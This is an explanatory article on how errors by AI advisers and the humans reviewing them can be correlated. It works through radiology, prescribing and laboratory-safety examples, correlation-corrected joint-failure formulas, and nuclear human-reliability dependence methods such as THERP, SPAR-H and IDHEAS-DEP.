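# Modeling dependence between AI advice and the human check on it

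## What does it mean for an AI's errors and a reviewer's errors to depend on each other?

In many uses of AI, the system gives advice, such as a label, score, flag or recommendation, and a person (the reviewer) checks it and makes the final decision. People who argue that this arrangement is safe often treat the reviewer as a second barrier, so that a mistake does harm only if it gets past both the AI and the reviewer. How much protection the reviewer adds depends on which cases the reviewer gets wrong. A reviewer who errs occasionally, on cases unrelated to the AI's errors, will catch nearly all of the AI's mistakes, while one with the same overall error rate who errs on the same cases as the AI will catch few of them.

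For example, a radiologist looking at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, has to decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. Software has marked places on the image that might be cancer. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration to makers of such software, describes the software's job as marking, highlighting or otherwise directing attention to parts of an image while a clinician interprets it. A case is AI-wrong if the software fails to mark a cancer or marks harmless tissue. The reviewer, here the radiologist (imaging researchers say "reader"), may still correct the mistake. If the reviewer's final decision is also wrong, the case is a joint failure.

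Risk analysts in the nuclear industry have long had to estimate how often people fail. Their field is called human reliability analysis. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines it in its glossary as a structured way to identify possible human failures and estimate their probability from data, models or expert judgment. The basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), which is the probability that a person fails at a defined task. A radiologist who misjudges 10 of every 100 mammograms has an HEP of 0.1 for that task. If she reads them without advice, 0.1 is also her unaided error rate.

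An HEP of this kind is an average over all cases, easy and hard, and a check on an AI needs something narrower. It needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. With counts in hand the idea is simple: set aside every case on which the AI was right, and work out how often the reviewer is wrong among the cases that remain. Statisticians write this as P(reviewer wrong | AI wrong), and read the vertical bar as "given that". The rate of joint failure follows from it:

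P(joint failure) = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer wrong | AI wrong)

This equation always holds. The two parties' errors are independent if the reviewer's probability of error when the AI is wrong equals the reviewer's overall error rate. If that probability is higher, the errors depend on each other in the dangerous direction. It can also be lower, when the reviewer is good at what the AI is bad at. Human reliability analysts met the same problem with successive human actions. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes how the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) handles it with five discrete levels of dependence.

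### A thousand invented cases

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and is wrong on 100 of them. A radiologist who reads the same scans without advice is also wrong on 100, including 30 that the AI got wrong. She then reads the scans again with the AI's advice and no memory of her first reading. This time she is wrong on 60 of the 100 scans the AI got wrong and on 18 of the other 900.

| Invented example | Cases | Reviewer wrong, unaided | Reviewer wrong, advice shown |
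|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| AI right | 900 | 70 | 18 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 100 | 78 |

Someone who knew only the two overall error rates and assumed independence would expect the AI and the radiologist to both be wrong on 10 scans. The radiologist is wrong on 10% of all scans, so she would also be wrong on 10% of the 100 scans the AI got wrong.

In fact she is wrong on 30 of them even when she reads alone, without seeing the AI's answer. Some scans are hard for both her and the AI, perhaps because the cancer is faint or the tissue around it is dense, and this shared difficulty accounts for the extra 20 errors. Her unaided error rate is 30% on the cases the AI gets wrong and just under 8% on the rest, so their errors are dependent even though no information has passed between them. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*,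 a study of AI in eye screening, shows that human arbitration can correct an AI's errors only where the human readers do not share them.

When the reviewer can see the AI's advice, joint failures rise from 30 to 60. The scans are the same, so difficulty cannot explain the rise. It comes from influence, the change that seeing the advice makes to the reviewer's decision. A rate of 60 in 100 is high but plausible. In one mammography experiment summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% correct to 45.5% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

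The conditional error probability is therefore 0.1 under independence, 0.3 with shared difficulty, and 0.6 once influence is added. The corresponding joint failure rates are 1%, 3% and 6% of all cases. Shared difficulty and influence both raise these rates, but they call for different remedies. A rule about when the reviewer sees the advice might reduce influence, but it would not make a faint cancer easier to see.

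The 30 joint failures that influence adds are a net figure. The advice may have caused 30 new errors by the radiologist and prevented none, or it may have caused 40 and prevented 10, where an obviously wrong mark made her look again. We can't tell which happened from the table, or from any study that reports only totals for each condition.

In the bottom row, total errors fall from 100 to 78. The AI and the radiologist each make 100 errors alone, so the pair does better than either, and by the usual standard the software works. But the radiologist has become a much weaker check on the AI's mistakes. Of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, she gets 70 right unaided and only 40 right when she sees its advice. The whole gain comes from the other 900 cases, where correct advice cuts her errors from 70 to 18. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on healthcare,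 reports this pattern across the literature: most research finds that decision support improves overall performance, but often fails to recognise the new errors it introduces.

The gains and losses also fall on different patients. In the example, at least 30 people get a wrong decision that the radiologist alone would have got right, and at least 52 get a right one that she would have missed. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe this as a possible transfer of risk from some patients to others, for instance from the average patient to those of a certain age or ethnic group. Whether the trade is a good one also depends on how much harm each error does, which these counts don't measure.

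The overall benefit is also more fragile than the drop from 100 to 78 suggests. The AI could be wrong more often if, for example, a hospital started using a different scanner. If the radiologist's rates in the table stayed the same, the advice would stop reducing total errors once the AI was wrong on about 16% of cases instead of 10%, and above that rate it would increase them.

### Anchoring and automation bias

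Psychologists have two terms for how seeing advice affects a judgment, and people often confuse them. One is anchoring, which means that a judgment stays too close to a value or answer the person saw beforehand. That answer can come from a colleague as well as from software. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* gives the example of a teacher who opens an essay that a detection tool has labeled "AI content: 87%". The number may anchor her view of the essay before she has assessed it in any detail.

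Automation bias is specific to machines. Alberdi and colleagues trace the phrase to Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in a flight simulator. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts the usual definition, which is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The person follows the output instead of searching for the evidence and weighing it. An anchored reviewer may examine everything and still end up too close to the number she started from, whereas a reviewer with the simplest kind of automation bias does not examine everything. The two are harder to separate in practice, since Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which some people collected all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

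Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to respond because the system flagged nothing, as when a radiologist misses a cancer that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked harmless tissue. European and North American radiology societies warn in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* that rapid reading makes omission errors more likely.

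"Omission" and "commission" have different meanings in nuclear risk analysis, which can confuse anyone who reads both literatures. The NRC defines an error of omission as failing to perform a required action, and an error of commission as performing a required action incorrectly or performing one that nobody required. Neither has to involve a machine. A radiologist who misses a cancer while reading alone has made an error of omission in the nuclear sense, but not in the automation-bias sense, which requires that she missed it because the software did not point to it.

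Lyell and colleagues measured both sorts of error in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists of medicines in a simulated electronic system, and planted one serious prescribing error in each scenario. Some scenarios had no alerts, some had a correct alert for the planted error, and the rest missed the planted error and had a false alarm about a safe medicine. The researchers told the students beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which was available from the alert.

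Without alerts the students missed the planted error in 49.1% of scenarios. With a correct alert they missed it in 8.3%, and with wrong advice in 77.8%. They left out a safe medicine in 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alarm, against 7.4% of those without alerts. So correct advice helped a great deal, and wrong advice left the students worse off than no advice at all. (The missing alert and the false alarm always came together, so some of the missed errors may be due to the false alarm drawing attention away.)

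Lyell and colleagues assigned scenarios to conditions at random within each level of complexity, so the wrong advice did not tend to fall on harder scenarios. The rise from 49.1% to 77.8% therefore reflects influence alone, not shared difficulty. A deployed AI, however, errs on the cases that are hard for it, and some of those are hard for people too. In the invented example, an experiment of this kind could measure how far wrong advice moves the radiologist, but it could not show that she starts from 30 errors in 100 on the cases the AI gets wrong, rather than from 10.

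Alberdi and colleagues argue that omission errors have several causes besides laziness. They base this partly on their own work with computer prompts in mammography, where the prompts could have harmful effects even when readers said they mistrusted the tool. A reader may cut short her search of the image because dealing with many false marks has used up her time. She may raise her threshold, so that she recalls a moderately suspicious spot only if the software marks it, when she would once have recalled it anyway. Or she may have learned, correctly, that an unmarked image seldom contains a cancer.

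That last route is awkward because the reader who takes it is reasoning well. If the software marks most cancers, the absence of a mark is evidence that the image is clear, and a reader who uses that evidence will do better on average. But she will also miss the cancers that the software misses. Alberdi and colleagues note that a user may miss some targets she would have caught alone while missing fewer overall. The radiologist in the invented example could be such a user, and it would be odd to blame her for reducing her errors from 100 to 78.

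The AI's influence can also cause errors when the AI is right. Alberdi and colleagues note that a reader who sees a true mark in a cluster of obviously false ones may discount the whole cluster and miss the cancer. The 18 errors on the 900 cases the AI got right could include some of these, so that figure too is a net result of errors prevented and errors caused.

### Who judges first

So far we have assumed that the radiologist sees the AI's advice as she reads the scan. She could instead read the scan, reach a provisional decision, and only then see the advice. Radiologists call the first arrangement a concurrent read and the second a second read, and the FDA lists this timing among the factors that may affect clinical performance. In a concurrent read, the advice can influence where she looks and how she interprets what she finds, whereas in a second read it can only lead her to revise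 a view she has already formed.

Studies often pool the two. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies of lung-nodule detection on CT scans, some with second reads and some with concurrent ones. Sensitivity, the share of real nodules that readers found, was 1.39 times as high with AI assistance as without, though the studies varied widely and Singh and colleagues call their findings exploratory. A gain like this corresponds to the bottom row of the table. It does not isolate the nodules that the software missed, which are the only ones that both the software and the reader could have missed.

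The distinction does not always hold in real workflows. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which radiologists could already see the AI's prediction of "normal" or "not normal" in their worklist. Some read all the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. The advice therefore affected how these radiologists would read an image before they started reading it.

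The order also determines what anyone can measure afterwards. If the radiologist records a provisional decision on each scan before the advice appears, the record includes both her 30 unaided errors on the cases the AI got wrong and her 60 final errors on those cases, so the two can be compared. If she sees the advice from the start, the record includes only the 60 final errors, and nobody can work out from that number how much is due to shared difficulty and how much to the influence of the advice.

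## Why does multiplying the two error rates overstate the pair's reliability?

Suppose nobody kept a record of which cases the AI and the reviewer each got wrong, so that all anyone has is their two overall error rates. It is tempting to multiply them. If the reviewer is wrong with probability p and the AI with probability q, this gives

P(both wrong) = p × q

Multiplying the two error rates gives the pair's error rate only if the errors are independent. If the reviewer errs more often than usual on the cases the AI gets wrong, the product is too small, so subtracting it from 1 overstates the pair's reliability.

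### A researcher who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 60%

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the rule to laboratory safety. It is a reply to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the test, judged current models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that an AI in a laboratory works alongside a person, so a hazard goes unnoticed only if both miss it.

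If a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 60%, multiplying their miss rates (0.2 × 0.4) implies that together they would miss 8%. The researcher alone would miss 20%, so Radpour reports a net safety gain of 12 percentage points. With an AI that finds 70%, the pair would miss 6%. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and finds only half the hazards, the pair would miss 15% even with the better AI.

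Radpour argues that an AI of modest accuracy can greatly reduce failures "when human and AI error modes are weakly correlated". Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous regime, gives uncritical deference to wrong outputs as an example, and wants future benchmarks to measure error correlation. But Radpour also claims that when an AI acts as an adviser or auditor, its errors "remain largely uncorrelated with human attentional failures". The 8% figure is correct only if the correlation is exactly zero, which neither phrase establishes. Radpour presents no measurement of the correlation between researchers' errors and models' errors.

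The argument for a low correlation is that a language model does not tire, get tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to bad practice. This is a good argument about random lapses, which have nothing to do with whether the AI will find the hazard. But people also miss hazards that are hard to notice. Static build-up, one of Radpour's examples, may well be hard for a model to notice too, particularly if nobody mentioned it in the description the model received.

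### Correcting the product

To put a number on the overlap, score each party 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The covariance of the two scores is the amount by which P(both wrong) exceeds p × q. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)), gives the correlation, ρ. Rearranged, this becomes

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same relation to an AI system and an AI that audits it. They note that if each misses faults at rate p, the rate at which both miss the same fault rises linearly from p² to p as the correlation between their misses goes from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 1, the auditor catches none of the faults the system misses.

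In the laboratory example, the square root is about 0.196. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 5.9 percentage points to the 8%, and the pair misses 13.9% of hazards. The gain over the researcher alone is about 6 points instead of 12. The table shows the same correction for all three of Radpour's pairs.

| Pair | Human alone misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 (Radpour) | Both miss, ρ = 0.1 | Both miss, ρ = 0.3 | Both miss, greatest overlap |
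|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human finds 80%, AI 60% | 20% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 20% |
| Human finds 80%, AI 70% | 20% | 6.0% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 20% |
| Human finds 50%, AI 70% | 50% | 15.0% | 17.3% | 21.9% | 30% |

A correlation of 0.3 is not an extreme assumption. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of small human committees and those of AI models on a set of oversight tasks. Using 0.41 in the first row of the table would give 16%.

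### How high and how low it can go

Even someone who knows nothing about the correlation can put limits on the answer. For any two events with probabilities p and q,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit on the rate of shared errors is the smaller of the two error rates, because every shared error counts toward both. The lower limit is zero unless the two error rates add up to more than 100%, in which case some of the errors have to coincide.

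For the researcher and the weaker AI, the share of hazards that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. At 0% the AI finds every hazard she misses, while at 20% it misses all of them too and she gains nothing from it. The AI helps the tired researcher even when their misses overlap as much as possible. She would miss 50 of every 100 hazards, and the AI would find 20 of those.

The limits also restrict the correlation. A person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 40% cannot miss exactly the same hazards, so their correlation cannot reach 1. In this example it can be at most about 0.61, and putting 0.8 into the formula would give an impossible answer. This maximum depends on the two error rates, which is a reason for caution in applying a correlation measured on one task to another.

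### When the person can see the AI's output

The 20% ceiling is based on the researcher's unaided error rate. Seeing what the AI has flagged may lead her to miss hazards she would have found alone. The inequality still holds, but p must now be her error rate after seeing the advice, which cannot be inferred from her unaided performance.

A researcher who treats anything the AI leaves unflagged as safe misses every hazard that the AI misses, so the joint failure rate is 40%, the AI's own miss rate. Even if she acts on every correct flag, the pair finds only 60% of hazards, compared with 92% under the product rule and the 80% she would have found alone. Joint failure can therefore exceed her solo miss rate of 20% and is limited only by the AI's miss rate.

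Deference doesn't have to be total for this to happen. Joint failure passes 20% as soon as she misses more than half of the hazards that the AI misses. The students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues went well above one half when the advice was wrong, though their task was very different. Shi and colleagues found a shift in the same direction. On questions that one model got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that saw candidate answers from a model were right 20.6% of the time. (They describe this as an observational comparison, so assistance may not account for the whole drop.)

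The product rule also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct flag. Of every 100 hazards, she would miss 20 on her own, and the AI finds 12 of those if the two parties' errors are independent. If she dismisses a quarter of those 12 flags, 3 more hazards are missed, and the pair misses 11% of hazards instead of 8%. The AI was right about these 3, so they are not joint failures, but they harm people just the same. Radpour recognises that the gain depends on the person's willingness to act on the AI's prompts, but the projected figures are not reduced to account for dismissed prompts.

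### Conditional independence in research on human-AI teams

Researchers who study complementarity, or when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, often start from a subtler assumption than the product rule. This assumption is conditional independence, which means that once some third thing is fixed, knowing one party's error gives no further information about the other's. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) assume, as part of what they call the default setting, that the clinician's judgment and the AI's are independent given the patient's true state, for instance whether a disease is present. They describe this as an idealised situation in which neither party has seen the other's output, and concede that it may not hold in many real deployments.

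Multiplying the two error rates assumes that the errors are independent, which is easy to defend for a single case. If the researcher and the AI assess one particular hazard separately, whatever chance remains in her judgment can't affect the AI's. But a joint failure rate covers many cases, and independence on each case doesn't imply independence across the whole set.

Suppose half the hazards are easy and half are hard. The researcher misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the AI misses 15% and 65%, so their overall miss rates are again 20% and 40%. Assume that errors are independent within each half, so the rates can be multiplied there. The researcher and the AI then both miss the same 0.75% of easy hazards and 22.75% of hard ones, or 11.75% of all hazards, whereas multiplying their overall rates gives 8%. The true figure is higher because a hazard the AI misses is probably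 a hard one, which the researcher is more likely to have missed too. Software-reliability theorists describe this with a difficulty function, the probability of failure on each case. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite their work when they warn that reviewers who share no technical component still miss the same hard inputs.

Campagner and colleagues assume independence given only the true state, which is a much stronger assumption than independence given the case. Patients with the same disease still differ in how visible it is. For independence to hold among them, an AI missing a lesion could not be evidence about whether the lesion was faint.

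Campagner and colleagues then drop the assumption. Their main result applies when the final decision never departs from an answer that the person and the AI share. In that case, the pair is more accurate than either member alone if and only if, when the two disagree, decisions that side with the person are right more often than wrong, and so are decisions that side with the AI. Researchers can check both conditions by counting cases, and the result holds whatever the correlation between the errors.

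However, a pair can pass this test and still share many errors. In one of their seven clinical datasets, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions, first alone and then with the output of a real AI tool. The pair was right about 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone. From the published counts, the two error rates multiply to 6.3%, but the endoscopists' first judgment and the AI were both wrong on 13.0% of readings. After the endoscopists had seen the advice, both were wrong on 15.7%, two and a half times the rate the product rule predicts.

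Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, use conditional independence at one particular step. They model a person who keeps to her own judgment when she is confident and otherwise follows the AI with some probability. The more often the AI has agreed with her on the cases she was confident about, the higher that probability. To work out how often the two disagree on those cases, they assume that, given the true answer, her being right or wrong conveys nothing about whether the AI will err. For yes-or-no decisions this gives

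disagreement = αL + (1−α)(1−L)

where α is her accuracy on the cases she is confident about and L is the AI's error rate on them.

If she is right on 90% of these cases and the AI is wrong on 20%, the formula gives disagreement on 26%. But if the AI also makes every one of her errors, the two agree on those cases and disagree on only 10%. In the model, she trusts the AI more the more often they agree, so she would follow it on 90% of the cases she is unsure about, instead of 74%.

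Amin and colleagues defend the independence assumption for the cases they apply it to, arguing that these cases are easy and that human mistakes on them tend to be random. They add that the formula generally fails if the person and the model share systematic weaknesses, and that a modeller would then need extra parameters to describe the dependence. Their defence seems reasonable, but it does not extend to hard cases, where one would expect most joint failures.

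The reviewer can also wrongly assume independence when she interprets the AI's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's signal and her own as conditionally independent even though they overlap. She counts the shared evidence twice, so the AI's agreement reassures her more than it should.

### When the product is good enough

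The correlation need not be positive. If the AI is strong where the person is weak, multiplying the error rates understates the pair's reliability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives one reason to expect people and machines to fail differently: small, deliberate alterations that reliably fool a classifier affect people only under severe time pressure, and even then much less. The paper treats the independence of a given person from a given machine as something to measure, and warns that an organisation can easily destroy it by the way it runs the review.

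Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who does not know how accurate the AI is. If her errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, and the AI's prediction has at least some minimum relation to the truth, she can combine its prediction with her own in a way that is guaranteed to beat ignoring the AI. Positive correlation makes this guarantee harder to get, since the AI then has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate. When Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and by language models, the errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

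Sometimes the product of the two error rates is about right. In another dataset from Campagner and colleagues, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, again with a real AI system. The orthopaedists' first judgment and the AI were both wrong on 4.9% of readings, close to the product of 4.7%. After the orthopaedists saw the AI's advice, both were wrong on 3.1%. The study used only 12 images, so it would be unwise to generalise from it, but it shows that positive dependence is not inevitable.

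A weak correlation may also matter little. At a correlation of 0.1, the researcher and the weaker AI both miss 10% of hazards instead of 8%, which is still half of what she misses alone. Radpour's broader point is that an AI well short of perfect can make a laboratory safer. That still holds with a fair amount of correlation, as long as the researcher acts on the flags and keeps searching as carefully as before.

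When errors are rare, even a weak correlation between them makes the product of the two error rates far too low. Suppose the person and the AI are each wrong on 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 case in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 11 in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.3 to about 31. The correlation therefore has to be much closer to zero for multiplying to be a good approximation with two accurate decision makers than with two mediocre ones, and multiplying gives its most impressive figures for accurate pairs.

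An analyst who has grounds to rule out negative dependence can still report the product of the two error rates, provided she labels it as the best case and gives the worst case beside it. For the researcher and the weaker AI, the best case would be 8%. The worst case would be 20% if the researcher judges without seeing the AI's output, or 40% if she sees it.

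## How does human reliability analysis calculate dependence?

The best and worst cases can be very far apart, so someone deciding whether a nuclear plant is safe enough needs a figure between them.

The gap grows with each additional human action. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to an accident, and estimates how likely each one is. Suppose one combination requires three operator actions to fail, each with an HEP of 0.001. Multiplying these gives one in a billion, small enough that an analyst might drop the combination from the study. But all three actions could fail together because the crew has misunderstood what is happening in the plant. Hamza, in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, points out that even the first reactor safety study, WASH-1400, did not treat human failures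 as independent, because doing so can produce unrealistically small probabilities.

### What THERP means by dependence

Swain and Guttmann (1980) described THERP's standard correction for dependence in a draft for comment of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The final edition followed in 1983. Dependence is chapter 7 of the draft but chapter 10 of the final edition, so equation numbers differ between the two. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, quote the 1983 definition, which says that two tasks are dependent if success or failure at one influences the probability of failure at the other. The tasks may be performed by the same person or by different people.

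Dependence is direct if the result of the first task changes the chance of failing at the second, as when an operator misreads a gauge and a colleague relies on that reading to set a valve. It is indirect if a condition such as a confusing procedure or a badly laid out panel makes both tasks more likely to fail. Direct dependence is similar to influence, and indirect dependence to shared difficulty. THERP uses the same arithmetic for both kinds.

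### The five equations

The analyst starts with the basic HEP, *k*, the probability of failing at the second task if the first has no effect on it. She then picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has an equation that converts *k* into the probability of failing at the second task given failure at the first. Matching equations use the basic probability of success, *n* = 1 − *k*, to give the probability of succeeding at the second task given success at the first.

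| Level | Degree of dependence, *a* | Failure after failure | Success after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | n |
| Low | 0.05 | (1 + 19k)/20 | (1 + 19n)/20 |
| Moderate | 0.143 | (1 + 6k)/7 | (1 + 6n)/7 |
| High | 0.5 | (1 + k)/2 | (1 + n)/2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The five failure equations are one equation with five different weights. As Yang and Park show, all of them have the form

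P(second fails | first fails) = a + (1 − a)k

where *a*, the degree of dependence, is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. It moves the answer from *k* towards certain failure.

The parameter *a* can be read as the fraction of occasions on which the second result repeats the first. On the rest, the second person works as if the first task had never happened. After a failure on the first task, she fails every time she repeats the result and on a fraction *k* of the other occasions, which gives the equation above. The same reasoning gives the success equations. If the two tasks have the same basic HEP, *a* is exactly the correlation ρ between the two errors. If their basic HEPs differ, *k* is no longer the second person's overall error rate. For example, someone with a basic HEP of 0.01 who repeats half the results of a colleague with an error rate of 0.1 will be wrong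 5.5% of the time overall.

The next table gives the probability of failing at the second task, given failure at the first, for three values of *k*.

| Level | k = 0.001 | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Low | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.229 |
| High | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.550 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When *k* is small, the conditional probability depends almost entirely on the level of dependence. Under low dependence, making the second person ten times as reliable, with an HEP of 0.001 instead of 0.01, lowers the conditional probability only from 6.0% to 5.1%. Even a second person with an HEP of zero would catch only 95% of the first person's failures under low dependence, 86% under moderate dependence and 50% under high dependence.

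The step from zero to low dependence, like a weak correlation, matters most when errors are rare. It multiplies a conditional probability of 0.001 by 51, but one of 0.1 by only 1.45. If each action in the accident that requires three failed actions depends on the one before, the joint probability is one in a billion at zero dependence, about 2.6 in a million at low, 21 in a million at moderate and 250 in a million at high. No plausible refinement of the three basic HEPs would change the joint probability that much.

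None of the five levels covers negative dependence, in which an error makes a later success more likely. For example, a person who finds one mistake in a colleague's work may then check the rest more carefully. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, contrast the traditional treatment with the full range of dependence that probability theory permits, including negative dependence.

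### Choosing a level

In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), the analyst first adjusts each basic HEP for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as training, stress and equipment quality. She then chooses the level of dependence before calculating the probabilities of success and failure for the whole sequence.

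THERP has no formula for choosing the level of dependence. The analyst considers how close the two tasks are in time and place, and how they are related in function. An operator who closes two neighbouring valves within a minute, as part of the same job, is likely to treat them as one action, so if she gets one wrong she will probably get the other wrong too. If the valves are in different buildings and belong to different systems, an error on one makes an error on the other only slightly more likely. Stress also raises dependence, since a person under stress is more inclined to rely on someone else's judgment. Similarity between the people involved raises it too, because colleagues with the same training, status and responsibilities tend to make the same assumptions.

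These considerations can conflict, and two competent analysts might reasonably choose different levels. When *k* is 0.001, choosing moderate rather than low dependence almost triples the conditional probability. Swain and Guttmann's chapter also covers estimating conditional probabilities directly, which avoids the levels when an analyst has better information.

According to Whaley and Kelly, analysts using THERP assume dependence by default and have to justify treating tasks as independent. THERP uses this default because its tasks are very small, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, and a person who performs several in a row rarely performs each one independently of the others.

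### One person checking another's work

The nearest precedent for a person reviewing an AI's advice is a person checking a colleague's work. Swain and Guttmann discuss this as "human redundancy" and tabulate estimated probabilities that a checker will miss errors. A separate table covers operators and maintainers who check valves that someone else has set.

The probability that a checker misses an error is already conditional on an error having been made. An analyst who takes such a figure and then adds a level of dependence could count the same effect twice. The analyst needs to know whether the figure describes a checker who judges a valve's position for herself or one who has watched a trusted colleague set it.

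SPAR-H, a simplified method from 2005 that uses THERP's five levels of dependence, has a rule for several checkers. Whaley and Kelly explain that the rule was adapted from THERP. If the operator errs and two checkers then fail, the second checker's failure is the third error in the sequence, and the analyst must assume at least moderate dependence. For a fourth error, the analyst must assume at least high dependence. The analyst may assume a lower level if she has a compelling reason and documents it.

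Suppose an operator makes an error 1% of the time, and each of three checkers would miss 10% of errors if they worked independently. If all three are independent, the joint failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If only the first is independent and the rule applies to the other two, the second misses 22.9% of the errors that reach it and the third misses 55%, which raises the joint failure rate to almost 13 in 100,000.

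Analysts had been applying this rule too widely, so Whaley and Kelly restrict it to a narrow situation. It applies only if the checker is standing over the operator's shoulder to catch the operator's errors and their relationship provides a psychological reason for dependence. In their example, dependence is likely if the two know and trust each other and the checker does not use a form. A form can make the checker record what she sees instead of agreeing with what she has been told. Whaley and Kelly say the rule is meant to make analysts question how rigorous the checking is.

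### SPAR-H and mistaken beliefs

In SPAR-H, analysts usually apply the dependence levels to human failure events, each of which combines many small tasks into one failure, such as failing to restore cooling water. To choose a level, they use a table with four factors: whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they take place in the same location, and whether the crew receives additional cues in between.

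Whaley and Kelly warn against using the table mechanically. They argue that dependence between such large events comes from mindset, a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. They consider independence the normal case for these events, so the analyst has to justify dependence, whereas THERP requires the analyst to justify independence. The analyst should also ask why the first action failed. If the operator understood the situation but his hand slipped, his next action is no more likely to fail than usual. If he misdiagnosed the problem, his next action is likely to be wrong too, unless something makes him reconsider.

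In this account, information that changes the person's understanding breaks dependence. It can come from an alarm, a colleague with a fresh view or a sign that the current approach is not working. Information that people explain away has no effect. A different crew or a long delay may help, but neither is guaranteed to break dependence, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief.

Whaley and Kelly illustrate this with an event at a shut-down reactor. An electrical disturbance opened a relief valve, draining about 2,000 gallons of cooling water. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes. The NRC later estimated how likely the event had been to damage the core. In the most important accident sequence, the operators fail to recognise the loss of water and then fail to inject more within the following 70 minutes. Whaley and Kelly assign these two failures zero dependence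 because, even if the operators had disbelieved the falling water level, the pumps would eventually have started to cavitate (draw in vapour instead of water) and set off alarms. They judge that this would have been enough to make the operators reconsider.

The choice of zero dependence matters because, if injection has a basic HEP of 0.001, even low dependence would make its failure 51 times as likely. Whaley and Kelly have good reasons for expecting the alarms to work, but they rely on an argument about psychology rather than a measurement. Operators who have already explained away one instrument might explain away an alarm too.

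They also warn against double counting. Stress, time pressure and complexity can make several actions more likely to fail, and THERP treats them as causes of dependence. In SPAR-H, the analyst normally includes them in each action's own error probability, and should then add a dependence correction only for any remaining influence, such as a misdiagnosis.

### IDHEAS-DEP and changed context

The NRC's newer method does without THERP's five levels. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask how the first failure changes the conditions under which people attempt the second action. They distinguish three ways in which this happens:

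- The failure has consequences for the second action, for instance by leaving less time for it or creating extra work (consequential dependency).
- The two actions draw on the same information or understanding, such as a shared procedure or mental model (cognitive dependency).
- The two actions compete for limited staff, tools, water or electricity (resource-sharing dependency).

The analysis has up to three steps. First, the analyst checks for five relationships between the two events: shared functions or systems, shared location, shared personnel, shared procedures, and closeness in time. She may conclude that the events are independent or that the first failure makes the second certain. Otherwise, she goes on to a quick screening calculation, a detailed one, or both.

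For the screening calculation, she lists the specific ways in which the first failure could make the second more likely, and discounts any that don't apply. Each one that remains has a low, medium or high impact value, Pd. She combines these with the second action's individual HEP, P2, by a probabilistic sum:

P(second fails | first fails) = 1 − (1 − P2)(1 − Pd₁)(1 − Pd₂)…

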